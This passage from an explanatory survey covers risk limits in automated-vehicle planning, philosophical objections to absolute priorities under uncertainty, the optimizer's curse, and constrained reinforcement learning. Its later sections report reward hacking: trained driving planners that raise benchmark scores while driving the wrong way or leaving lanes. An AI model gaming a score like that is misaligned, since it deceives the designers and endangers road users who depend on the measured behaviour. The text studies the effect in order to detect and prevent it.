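The Munich planner's cap on risk is such a limit, called the *maximum acceptable risk* or R_max. Geisslinger sorts the candidate trajectories into four *validity levels*, here from worst to best:

1. The car is physically unable to follow the trajectory.
2. The planned trajectory leads to a collision.
3. The trajectory exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
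4. The trajectory is valid.

The planner selects from the best level that contains any trajectory. If no trajectory is valid, it drops comfort and mobility from its cost function and minimizes risk alone:

J = w_R · J_Risk + w_M · J_Mobility + w_C · J_Comfort, if some trajectory is valid

J = J_Risk, otherwise

The car therefore always has a plan, and no saving of time can justify exceeding the limit if a valid alternative exists.

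The order of the second and third levels can produce a bad result. Suppose the car can either scrape an empty parked car or swerve, which has a 20% chance of seriously injuring a cyclist. The scrape carries almost no risk because the harm scale ignores property damage, but it is in the second level because it is a planned collision. The swerve is in the third because the car will most likely miss the cyclist. The planner would therefore swerve, even though the German ethics code puts people before property. Merging the two levels and choosing the trajectory with the lowest risk would avoid this.

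The limit works as intended in Geisslinger's scene with the slow scooter. The car overtook the scooter when risk had no cap, but stayed behind it with R_max at 10⁻⁷, although nobody had programmed a rule about safe distances. This required a planning horizon of two seconds, because with only one second the planner could not properly assess the risk of overtaking.

Geisslinger also tested different limits on the 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, first with a planner that had no risk term in its cost function and then with the full ethical planner. The average risks are in units of 10⁻⁵:

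| R_max | Average risk, no risk cost | Average risk, ethical planner | Total harm, ethical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.8 | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 8.29 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.13 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.25 | 2.46 | 12.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.63 | 2.48 | 12.73 |

The risk cost alone reduced the average risk by about 65%, while the best limit alone reduced it by 34%. One would expect this difference if a limit does not affect risks below it. Using a risk cost and a limit together worked best.

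Stricter limits did not always make driving safer. Without a risk cost, tightening the limit from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced the share of moments with a risk above 10⁻⁵ from 4% to 3%, but the average risk rose slightly because very high risks became more common. For the ethical planner, total harm was lowest at 10⁻⁵ and rose again at 10⁻⁶. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulated road users, who do not react when the car slows down or stops. This explanation is plausible, although real drivers also sometimes fail to react in time.

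*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), an earlier study by the Munich university, proposed the threshold as a way to make decisions about manoeuvres transparent. It also used 2,000 scenarios and found that lower thresholds can reduce risk. Geisslinger's figures support this finding, but they don't show that risk falls steadily as the threshold is lowered.

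The collective planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues presented in 2026 treats risk as a weighted cost and sets no limit on it, so a large enough gain in travel efficiency can outweigh any risk.

### Who sets the number

Geisslinger and colleagues observe that authorities already limit risk indirectly through speed limits and rules on safe distances. A planner with a chance constraint needs an explicit numerical limit, but the laws and standards for automated driving do not provide one for a single manoeuvre.

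A regulator could start from human crash rates, but they are hard to convert into a limit on risk per planning step. Suppose the regulator demands an average of 500,000 km between collisions. A car that drives at 10 m/s and replans ten times a second covers 1 m per step, so its average risk per step must not exceed two in a billion. With a limit of 0.1% per step, a car that was always at the limit would collide about once per kilometre if the risks were independent. Real cars are far below the limit most of the time, so a loose limit may still give a good safety record. The regulator cannot convert between the limit and the crash rate without data on how often the planner comes close to the limit.

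Geisslinger and colleagues also expect the public to demand that automated vehicles be considerably safer than human drivers. The 2023 threshold study therefore compares automated driving with other kinds of mobility and adjusts for ethical and psychological effects. It takes the idea of weighing risks against benefits from the approval of medicines. But patients usually benefit from the medicine whose risks they accept, whereas a cyclist gains nothing when a car saves time by passing.

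The same objection applies to letting users choose the acceptable risk. In Ono and colleagues' work, passengers set it for their own flight, which is reasonable as long as they bear most of the risk. A car's passengers have no comparable right to set the risk for people outside. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users on the acceptable level.

Regulation could make such an agreement binding, but this would change road safety policy well beyond automated cars. Tingvall and Lie write in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* that a predefined level of risk would turn safety from an economic factor in cost-benefit models into a boundary condition of the road transport system. Road planners would then face the same choice that arises in trajectory planning, where safety can be a cost term or a hard constraint.

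A survey experiment by Krügel, at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, provides some evidence about what the public would accept. Participants' preferences differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. These results favour limits that account for the severity of harm and distinguish between the people at risk. However, they do not establish how high the limits should be, and people who accept a risk in a survey may judge it differently when a car passes them on the road.

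## Whether an absolute priority makes sense under uncertainty

A car is never certain to leave a cyclist the required 1.5 m, so its designer has to decide how unlikely a violation must be before the car may pass. Some philosophers object to *lexical priority*, the claim that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a higher requirement, arguing that no such threshold is compatible with an absolute priority. Lexical priority is the moral counterpart of the order that a cascade enforces.

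### Two skiers and one bullet

The best-known case comes from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a version in which two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman's moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident. Each skier independently has probability p of being innocent.

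Suppose the theory allows a shot if the probability of killing an innocent person is below 10%, and the probability p that each skier is innocent is 8%. The marksman may shoot either skier. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 2p − p², or 15.4%, so the marksman may not shoot both. One could reply that the limit applies only to single acts. But a marksman might hit both skiers with one bullet, and that single act would have a 15.4% probability of killing an innocent person. The theory would then allow killing both skiers with two bullets but forbid killing them with one, which is hard to believe.

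A planner can face the same problem. Suppose it limits the risk of each plan to 5%, and passing each of two cyclists carries a 4% risk of leaving too little room. If the cyclists are two seconds apart, a five-second plan that passes both has a risk of 7.8% and exceeds the limit. If they are ten seconds apart, they fall into separate plans and the car may pass both. Whether the car may pass both therefore depends on the length of the planning horizon, which engineers probably chose for reasons other than moral ones.

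### Huemer's three options

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extended the objection to every theory with a lexical priority. There are three ways such a theory can treat an act that might violate the higher requirement.

*Zero tolerance* forbids an act if the probability of a violation is above zero. Almost any act has some chance of breaking a promise that the agent has forgotten, so an absolutist about promises would have to condemn nearly everything. Similarly, with the bell-curve sensor errors of the cyclist scene, a car that plans a gap of 3 m still has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of leaving less than 1.5 m. No planned gap brings that chance to zero, so under zero tolerance the car could never pass the cyclist.

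A cascade with the probability of harm as its top tier does little better, because it keeps the car parked if driving raises that probability by even one in a billion. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's description of people who must "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". A designer could get the car moving by assuming that the position error never exceeds 0.9 m, which makes a planned gap of 2.4 m always sufficient. But under the bell curve, about 0.13% of errors exceed 0.9 m in the dangerous direction, so the assumption amounts to a risk threshold.

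*Maximal tolerance* applies the priority only when a violation is certain, so the constraint remains in the code but never binds. A planned gap of 0.5 m leaves the cyclist too little room in about 99.96% of passes, but because a violation is still not certain, the planner may choose that gap if it saves enough time.

A *risk threshold* lies between these extremes. A large enough benefit can justify a risk only if the risk is below the threshold. This is the philosophical version of a chance constraint, and it leads to the skier problem. If each pass has a 5% risk of a violation and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in twenty passes is 64%.

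Huemer turns this into a paradox with a principle called "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and vice versa, then it is appropriate to do both. The principle doesn't apply when one act changes the effect of the other, as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. Passing one cyclist normally has no effect on the risk to the next, so the principle applies. But if the 5% limit covers both a single pass and a whole day, it permits each of the twenty passes while forbidding all twenty together.

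Courts have the same difficulty with a rule never to punish an innocent person. If they require certainty of guilt, they can convict nobody, and if they accept anything less, they will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials.

### Absolute rules about the plan

Zero tolerance is more plausible if it covers only what an agent can be sure of. Huemer considers the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intentionally harming innocent people is always wrong but harming them as a side effect is sometimes permissible. A pilot who is unsure whether a bomb will kill civilians may still know that killing them is not the aim.

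A planner's counterpart to an intention is its planned trajectory. Many hard constraints are conditions on this trajectory that the planner can check exactly and enforce without exception, such as a planned gap of at least 1.5 m or a planned speed below 30 km/h near a cyclist.

Huemer objects that an absolute rule about what an agent intends still has to deal with uncertainty. An agent may intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, and then needs a threshold for how probable innocence must be before the rule applies. Likewise, a planner needs a threshold for how probable it must be that an object is a cyclist before the rule about cyclists applies. An absolute rule about the plan is therefore coherent, but how much it protects anyone depends on thresholds set elsewhere in the system.

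### Where a threshold could come from

Critics also ask why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tried to derive a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. This makes choosing a dominated option hard to defend.

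Applied to the cyclist, the argument ranks four outcomes from best to worst:

1. The car waits, and passing would have left too little room.
2. The car passes with enough room.
3. The car waits needlessly.
4. The car passes too closely.

If the probability of a close pass is p, waiting leads to one of the two best outcomes with probability p, and passing does so with probability 1 − p. Waiting never leads to the worst outcome, so it dominates passing when p is at least 50%. A planner would compare the candidates' cumulative probabilities in this way and discard every dominated candidate.

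With a 50% limit, up to half the passes could be too close. Tarsney concedes that such a limit is far too lax for serious constraints, such as the one against punishing the innocent, and presents it as a minimum requirement that other principles could make stricter.

The derivation also depends on ranking an avoided violation above every gain in time. An ordinary cost function penalizes violations but gives no bonus for avoiding them, so waiting has the same value whether or not passing would have caused a violation. Passing has some chance of a better result unless a violation is certain, so waiting dominates only in that case, which again means maximal tolerance. Tarsney argues that the ranking of avoided violations matters less when an agent is also uncertain about the overall value of its options, and that enough such uncertainty can bring the threshold close to zero.

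### Whether permissions have to add up

One reply to the aggregation paradox is to keep a running total of risk, so that earlier risks reduce what an agent may do later. With a daily limit of 5% and a 1% risk per pass, a car could pass five cyclists and would then have to wait behind the sixth. The sixth cyclist would get more protection than the first five only because of the car's earlier passes. Huemer raises the same objection about juries. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in its next case. If the total included other juries' verdicts, the standard of proof would climb towards certainty. A running total for a fleet of cars would have a similar effect.

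Another reply sets the limit separately for each person at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008). The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than an 8% risk of being wronged. A planner would use one chance constraint per road user. But the paradox returns when the risks fall on the same person. If a cyclist catches up with a car at every red light, the car may pass the cyclist four times, and four passes at 4% each give a 15% chance of at least one violation.

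Per-person risk limits can also favour the worse of two options. In one of Huemer's cases, with a limit of 10%, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. The soldier could instead launch a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The limit rules out the shot but allows the missile, because nobody's risk from the missile exceeds 10%. A planner with only per-person limits of 5% would likewise choose a 5% risk to each of forty people at a bus stop over a 5.1% risk to one cyclist.

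Tarsney's own solution, called Minimalism, judges each choice separately and permits a combination of choices if each one is permissible. The combination has no risk score of its own. Shooting two skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices if the marksman could have shot either one alone. For a planner, this means that the verdict no longer depends on the length of the planning horizon. If the car can pass one cyclist and stay behind the other, it checks the two risks separately, even when a single plan includes passing both.

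The solution does not help when the agent must take both risks or neither. If the two cyclists ride so close together that the car cannot pull in between them, passing them is a single choice with a 7.8% risk, which the 5% limit forbids. If there were a gap between them, the same two risks would be acceptable, because the limit would apply to each pass separately. Tarsney admits that the corresponding verdict about the skiers is extremely counterintuitive.

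Tarsney defends this position by showing that every absolutist has to accept something similar. His chain of cases starts with an agent who takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. The agent then takes a thousand such risks over a lifetime, then takes them all at once, then takes them all by pressing a single button. In the last case, the agent knowingly kills ten innocent people to save 10,000. Anyone who accepts the first case and rejects the last must find a moral difference between two neighbouring cases. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place for that difference is where a thousand separate choices become one.

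### Ignoring the smallest risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argued that decision theory offers overlooked tools for handling lexical priorities. As Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the resulting model gives each outcome a list of values instead of a single number, with lives first and headaches second, for example. It then leaves out any outcome whose probability is below a small threshold and compares the expected values of the rest in lexicographic order. A planner would delete the least likely branches from its tree of possible futures and run a cascade on the rest. The car can drive because the planner ignores the remote chance of a fatal accident.

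But the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. In Smith's example, somebody wants to cure a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. Suppose the model ignores risks below two in ten million. If poisoning counts as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, and the model forbids handing over a pill. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the model ignores them all. A planner that splits "the other car cuts in" into an early and a late version could ignore the danger in the same way.

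Barrington adds that such a model treats a very small risk and a much smaller one the same, since it ignores both. Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most likely one. This always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

Smith's remedy is to ignore abnormal outcomes, which are those that would call for a special explanation, whatever their probability. A crash on a short drive with a sober driver and working brakes would need explaining. Picking a poisoned pill at random would not, so that outcome always counts, even at a probability of one in a billion. Splitting an outcome into finer versions can't make all of them abnormal, and the verdicts stop changing once outcomes are divided finely enough.

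A planner would need both the probabilities of failures and a ranking of them by how much explanation they require. It might ignore sabotaged brakes but not ordinary measurement noise. But if it treats noise as a random draw, no error may ever be abnormal enough to ignore, and the car would again have zero tolerance for risk. Smith also leaves open the problem that an outcome can be abnormal and still quite probable. A planner should not ignore a likely crash just because it would require explanation.

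### Capping the lesser good

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach later proved that absolutists who judge an act solely by whether its own risk exceeds a fixed limit must violate at least one of a set of reasonable conditions. One condition is that describing a series of acts as a single act must not change the verdict. Rules that compare the available options can satisfy all the conditions. One such rule maximizes expected values in lexicographic order, but Lee-Stronach grants that under this rule the slightest chance of doing right outweighs any amount of good, however certain. A car that followed this rule would face the problem of the parked cascade.

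The other rule puts a ceiling on the lesser good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units in total, and killing an innocent person costs 1,000. No number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. With the same figures, a planner could minimize

J = 1,000 · p + 100 · (1 − e^(−T/60))

where p is the probability of leaving the cyclist too little room and T is the delay in seconds. To avoid a wait of 30 seconds, the car accepts a risk of up to 3.9%. For five minutes it accepts 9.9%, and for any longer wait it never accepts more than 10%.

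Barrington objects that a ceiling distorts choices close to it. If saving lives ranks above money but has its own ceiling, a charity president who is already sure to save five million lives would value one more life at less than a dollar. The distortion matters little if only delay has a ceiling, since it just gives further delay less weight when a car is already very late. It would matter more in a middle tier, such as harm to animals, where the planner could give almost no weight to further victims.

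### Filtering first, then weighing

Under Barrington's alternative, *filtered maximization*, the agent first discards every option whose expected violation of duty is too large, then chooses the best of the rest by total expected value, which includes the remaining risk. In the main example, a killing has a value of −10 million and the filter is set at −1,000, so an option may carry at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. A well-maintained car with a risk of one in a million per trip scores −10 and passes the filter. A self-driving car that is equally convenient and much safer also passes, and the agent chooses it because its lower risk gives it a higher total expected value.

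With several tiers of duties, the agent applies one filter per tier, and each filter also counts violations of the tiers above it. The agent therefore doesn't reject an option for violating a lower duty slightly more if it violates a higher one much less.

The Munich planner has nearly the same structure, with its maximum acceptable risk as the filter. Any planner that filters this way needs a fallback for when no option passes, as the Munich planner has.

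But the filter is still a threshold, and expected violations add up. The well-maintained car scores −10 on each trip to work, so 250 trips score −2,500. The filter permits its owner to drive to work on any given day, but it would reject a decision to commute by car for a year. Barrington's method handles single choices better than its rivals do, but it doesn't specify how much driving counts as one choice.

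### Priorities that survive the objection

Huemer's solution is to give up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a probability p of a violation has the weight p × W. Twenty passes with a 5% risk each then count the same as one certain violation. If each pass is worth its risk regardless of the others, all twenty together are worth their combined risk, and the paradox disappears. But a large enough benefit can then justify any risk, even a certain violation. Huemer accepts this because W can be so large that a benefit could outweigh it only in extreme circumstances.

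The argument is strong against a planner that applies a strict order to raw probabilities of harm, because such a planner either stays parked or chooses entirely on the basis of imperceptible differences in risk. But it does not show that every priority must become a finite weight that enough saved time can outweigh. A filter or a capped delay cost limits risk no matter how much time could be saved.

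The paradox also depends on applying one limit to the probability of *at least one* violation over any stretch of driving. A designer can limit the rate of violations per pass instead. If every pass has at most a 0.1% risk, the expected number of violations is at most one per thousand passes, however long the car drives. If each pass is permitted under this limit, so is any series of them. An absolutist can object that a fleet making a million passes might then leave about a thousand cyclists too little room, and that its operator knows this in advance. But people who run a court system that convicts on less than certainty also know in advance that they are likely to convict some innocent people.

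Whether the cyclists have reason to accept such a rate is a separate matter. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, considers a risk acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Cyclists could gain from such a system if automated cars passed them more safely than human drivers do.

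## What strong optimizers do to a written priority

A risk limit of 0.1% per pass protects cyclists only if the planner's risk estimates are accurate for the passes it selects. Selection makes this less likely, because a search for low estimated risk finds trajectories whose risk the planner has underestimated as well as safe ones. It also finds mistakes in the formula, and a more thorough search finds more of both kinds of error.

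### The best-looking of a hundred candidates

Suppose a planner compares 100 ways of passing a cyclist, each with a true 2% risk of leaving too little room. The planner's risk estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, roughly what Monte Carlo sampling gives with 800 samples. On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates is about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value, or about 0.75%. The trajectory with that estimate appears to meet a 1% limit, although the true risk of every trajectory is twice the limit.

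| Candidates | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one passes the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.23% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.75% | 90% |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out their short proof, which in terms of risk runs as follows. Let s be the candidate with the lowest estimate and b the one that is truly safest. The estimate for s is no higher than the estimate for b, and the true risk of s is no lower than that of b. Hence

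estimate(s) − risk(s) ≤ estimate(b) − risk(b)

The right-hand side is zero on average, because the estimates are unbiased and b does not depend on them. The left-hand side is therefore zero or negative on average, so the planner tends to underestimate the risk of whatever it selects.

In this example, the planner's choice among the 100 is no worse than a random one, since all are equally risky. Its mistake is to pass at all when it should have waited. The effect shrinks if one candidate is clearly safer than the rest, because the planner will then usually pick it because it is safer. It also shrinks if the errors are positively correlated. Two trajectories that differ by 10 cm depend on the same measurement of the cyclist's position, so 100 candidates may behave like a handful of independent ones. But a shared error can also make all 100 look safe at once.

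Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards what is normal for options of that kind. If such passes have risks that average 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the estimation error has the same standard deviation, the estimate should move halfway to the average. The 0.75% estimate becomes about 1.4%, and the trajectory no longer meets the limit. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the figures for what is normal. A planner that uses sampling can also draw a second, independent batch of samples for every candidate that meets the limit. In the example, this reduces the share of scenes in which some candidate is accepted from 90% to about 5%. New samples do not help if the error lies in the model that generates them.

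That situation is common because many planners select trajectories with a learned score. *RAPiD* (2026) describes a planner that generates several trajectories and drives the one a neural network rates highest. If the network scores a trajectory wrongly, scoring it again gives the same wrong result, and generating more candidates gives the planner more chances to find one that the network overrates.

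### Formulas with the wrong sign or the wrong yardstick

Perfect estimates would not help with a formula that rewards the wrong thing. W-SQP, the planner with four tiers of squared penalties, has a traffic-light rule that shows how small such a mistake can be. Hajieghrary and colleagues use the term

w(d) · (v − v_stop), with w(d) = max(0, 1 − d/R)

where d is the distance to the stop line, v the car's speed, v_stop the speed that counts as stopping and R the distance at which the rule starts to apply. Close to the line, a higher speed means a larger violation. The "max" looks like a detail, but without it w(d) becomes negative beyond R. If R is 50 m and v_stop is close to zero, a car 100 m from a red light would have w = −1. Its term would be −10 at 10 m/s and −15 at 15 m/s, so it would improve by speeding up towards the light. Hajieghrary and colleagues noticed this and added the clamp.

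The damage from such an error depends on how the term enters the problem. If it were added directly to a cost function, it would reward every extra metre per second. In W-SQP it is a soft constraint whose slack cannot fall below zero, so a term of −15 lowers the cost no more than one of −10. Without the clamp, only a car slower than v_stop would gain from accelerating. A one-sided constraint limits the effect of a wrong sign, which is a practical reason to write safety terms that way.

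A driving score can also favor one kind of driving over others that are just as good. Two of the rules that Hajieghrary and colleagues use for scoring require the car to stay near the path of a recorded human driver, one within 2.4 m and the other within 4 m and a small difference in heading. The recorded driver scores 100% on both by definition. W-SQP scored 10.1 points lower on average, although it nearly matched the recorded drivers on the safety and traffic rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues use an empty two-lane road to prove that the two rules can penalize equally good driving. A car that copies the recorded speed and steering exactly, but one lane over, does equally well on every other rule and fails these two. A planner optimized for such a score would learn to copy the recorded drivers, including their habit of passing too close to objects at the side.

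Their scores for rules that rarely apply are also easy to misread, because each score is the percentage of all time steps without a violation, including steps where the rule does not apply. If a stop sign matters for 1% of a drive, a car that ignores it still scores 99%. Twelve of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs and on yielding at crosswalks, have no term in W-SQP's optimization. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute W-SQP's good scores on these twelve to the rules rarely applying or to side effects of other terms, and list this as a limitation.

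### Loopholes in driving rewards and benchmarks

A *loophole* lets an agent score well while driving in a way the designer did not intend. The standard example is an agent that drives in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly. Abouelazm and colleagues found a similar loophole in published driving rewards. Many of these rewards measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so they also reward driving away from the destination. Measuring distance along the route fixes this.

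Knox and colleagues, whose indifference tests exposed low crash penalties, also proposed a test for loopholes. The designer takes a trajectory with undesirable behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two scores. If the original trajectory scores higher, there is probably a loophole. In 2021 they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, perhaps because designers had tuned their rewards until the obvious ones disappeared. They found milder cases, such as a racing car that always stayed in the centre of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, although the fastest line lies elsewhere.

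The evidence has since become stronger, because developers now train planners directly on benchmark scores. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark whose original score is

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

The two factors in front act like hard constraints because a zero in either makes the whole score zero, while the terms in the last bracket trade off against each other. Driving on the correct side of the road has a weight of zero. The group built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on everything the score measures, with one of each pair in the wrong lane. The wrong-way trajectories covered an average of 8.80 m against the traffic, and the mean difference in score was 0.00002.

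A gap in a score does no harm if nobody drives through it. The group therefore compared planners before and after reinforcement learning, using released versions that had first learned to imitate human driving. The figures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Planner | Benchmark score | Correct direction | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
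| ReCogDrive, large | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 |

Both versions of ReCogDrive improved on the score but got worse on the two measures the score leaves out. Qwen-Drive's small change in direction is within the statistical noise. NoRD improved on every measure, so optimizing a score does not always worsen what it omits. NoRD started from a much lower level, where driving better in general was still the easiest way to raise the score. It also selects its trajectories from a fixed set derived from human driving, which may keep it from choosing stranger trajectories, though the study did not test this.

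A planner can also find a loophole through search, without further training. TOAD, another planner in the study, searches for high-scoring trajectories while the car is driving and leaves its network unchanged. The candidates with the highest predicted scores did better on the benchmark but drove in the correct direction less often.

Thresholds create a different problem because they score all passing trajectories the same. The comfort term is pass or fail, and planners failed it in only 0.14% of evaluations, so it rarely affected the score. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of one planner's 800 candidate trajectories tied for the highest score, with peak sideways accelerations ranging from about 1 to 6.3 m/s². A planner that breaks such ties arbitrarily may give its passengers a much rougher ride without improving its score.

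NAVSIM also scores a plan only after a simulated controller has followed it, and the controller smooths out abrupt movements in the plan. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in the small ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Zhu and colleagues then ran planners in 288 scenes with and without such a controller. With it, reinforcement learning cut the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27. Without it, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, and reinforcement learning raised the number from 26 to 111. Training may have made the planner rely on the smoothing, but the study did not isolate the cause.

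An earlier run without the controller showed that single plans can be misleading. After reinforcement learning, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans had the car about to slow down. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. Checking each plan separately would have missed that the car kept postponing its braking.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found two loopholes in a Waymo benchmark that compares a planned trajectory with up to three trajectories rated by humans. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the plan can stray from the rated trajectories in between. It also counts only the best match, so a planner can specialize in whichever rated trajectory is easiest to imitate. For training, the researchers checked the position every second from one to five and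 averaged over the rated trajectories, using weights that the planner cannot influence. The first loophole is smaller but still open, because a car at 10 m/s travels 10 m between checks.

### Three ways to put a priority into training

In reinforcement learning, the designer can enter a moral priority as a penalty, as a limit or as a strict order. Let π be a policy, J(π) the total reward it earns on an average drive and D(π) the total cost it causes, for instance risk to other people. With a penalty, training maximizes

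J(π) − w · D(π)

for a fixed weight w, which is the exchange rate of a weighted cost function.

A *constrained* problem maximizes J(π) among the policies with D(π) ≤ η, where η is the limit. Training usually handles the limit with a Lagrangian:

maximize over π, minimize over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ · (D(π) − η)

The multiplier λ acts as a weight on cost that training adjusts, raising it while the average cost is above η and lowering it once the average falls below. The designer chooses a level of risk instead of an exchange rate between reward and cost, and training finds the rate that goes with it. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing until the reward hardly matters, much as it would under a very stiff slack penalty. After training, λ is fixed, and the finished network has no mechanism for checking the limit on the road.

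For a strict order, training can imitate the cascade by first looking for the lowest expected harm any policy can reach, then maximizing reward among policies close to that minimum. Another version applies the order to each action. The network estimates the harm that will follow from each action, and the agent discards every action that is clearly worse than the least harmful one, then chooses among the rest by reward. As in a cascade, this needs some tolerance for near-ties, and the tolerances add up over a whole drive. If the agent may accept 0.001 more expected harm than necessary at each of 300 steps, it can end up as much as 0.3 above the minimum. The optimizer's curse also applies again, because the agent keeps picking the lowest of several uncertain estimates of harm.

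### What a limit on average cost permits

A constrained policy has to keep its cost within the limit on average, which is a much weaker requirement than keeping it there on every drive. Suppose a cautious policy earns a reward of 10 per drive at no cost, and a reckless one earns 20 at a cost of 6. With a limit of 0.6, the best combination is to drive recklessly one time in ten. This meets the limit exactly and earns an average of 11, more than driving cautiously every time. A policy that causes a cost of 60 on one drive in a hundred, and none on the others, also meets the limit.

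Discounting, which training commonly uses to give later costs less weight, weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, harm 30 seconds into a drive counts for 5% of its true size. A designer can replace the average with a measure of the worst cases, such as conditional value-at-risk, or put a hard filter behind the policy. Estimating the worst cases takes far more data than estimating the average, because most drives contain none.

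The limit also doesn't constrain the policy during the part of training before the policy meets it. The multiplier rises because the policy has exceeded the limit, so the method learns from violations. These hurt nobody in a simulator, but the same procedure in a real car would expose people to the risks the limit is supposed to prevent. Training can also end without the policy ever having met the limit.

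### EthicAR, an agent trained under a risk limit

*Learning to Drive Ethically* reports all of this in one experiment. Its agent, EthicAR, chooses a target speed, a target position across the road and the time to reach them, and conventional controllers carry this out. The cost combines the Munich planner's terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off with equal weights. A selfish version of the cost counts only the risk to the agent's own car. The reward covers speed, progress and smoothness. It also adds 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road carries the same 15-point penalty as hitting a person, so the priority on people depends almost entirely on the cost limit.

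The agents trained for 1.5 million time steps in simulated scenes, built from 1,300 recorded Waymo scenarios. Because high risks are rare, EthicAR stores its experiences and replays the surprising ones more often, and it has a memory of recent moments. The researchers also trained versions without the replay method, without the memory, with the cost as a simple penalty in the reward, and with no cost at all. On 75 new scenarios, the average risk to other road users was:

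| Agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Without prioritized replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Without memory | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Cost as a penalty (no limit) | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| No cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

Only the full agent became safer for others each time the limit tightened. In the two reduced versions, the strictest limit led to the highest risk. During training with a limit of 1.0, the reduced versions reached about the same reward as EthicAR but did not keep their costs below the limit, so a designer who looked only at the reward would have missed the violation. Writing a constraint into the problem therefore does not guarantee that a learned policy meets it.

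At the strictest limit, EthicAR protected others without putting its own passengers at greater risk. The risk to its own car was 0.029, compared with 0.041 for the selfish version. At a limit of 1.0, the selfish version's car had a slightly lower risk (0.025 against 0.031). In a scene much like the cyclist example, with dense oncoming traffic, the agent without a cost overtook with a small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. Because the limit applies to average cost, it still allowed three isolated dangerous moments in which EthicAR had less than two seconds to a possible collision and imposed a risk above 0.25.

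The experiment supports letting training find the weight on the cost, but it does not establish that a constraint is inherently safer than a penalty. The Lagrangian also ends up with some weight on the cost, and a penalty with a better-chosen weight might have done as well. The results vary a great deal between scenarios (0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074). The evaluation uses the same risk formula as the training, so it would not reveal a loophole in that formula. The agent received perfect information about its surroundings, and the pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded paths, with some noise added in the risk calculation. Equal weights also put the cost above the threshold for levelling down.

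### The Ethical Decision Head and its two raters

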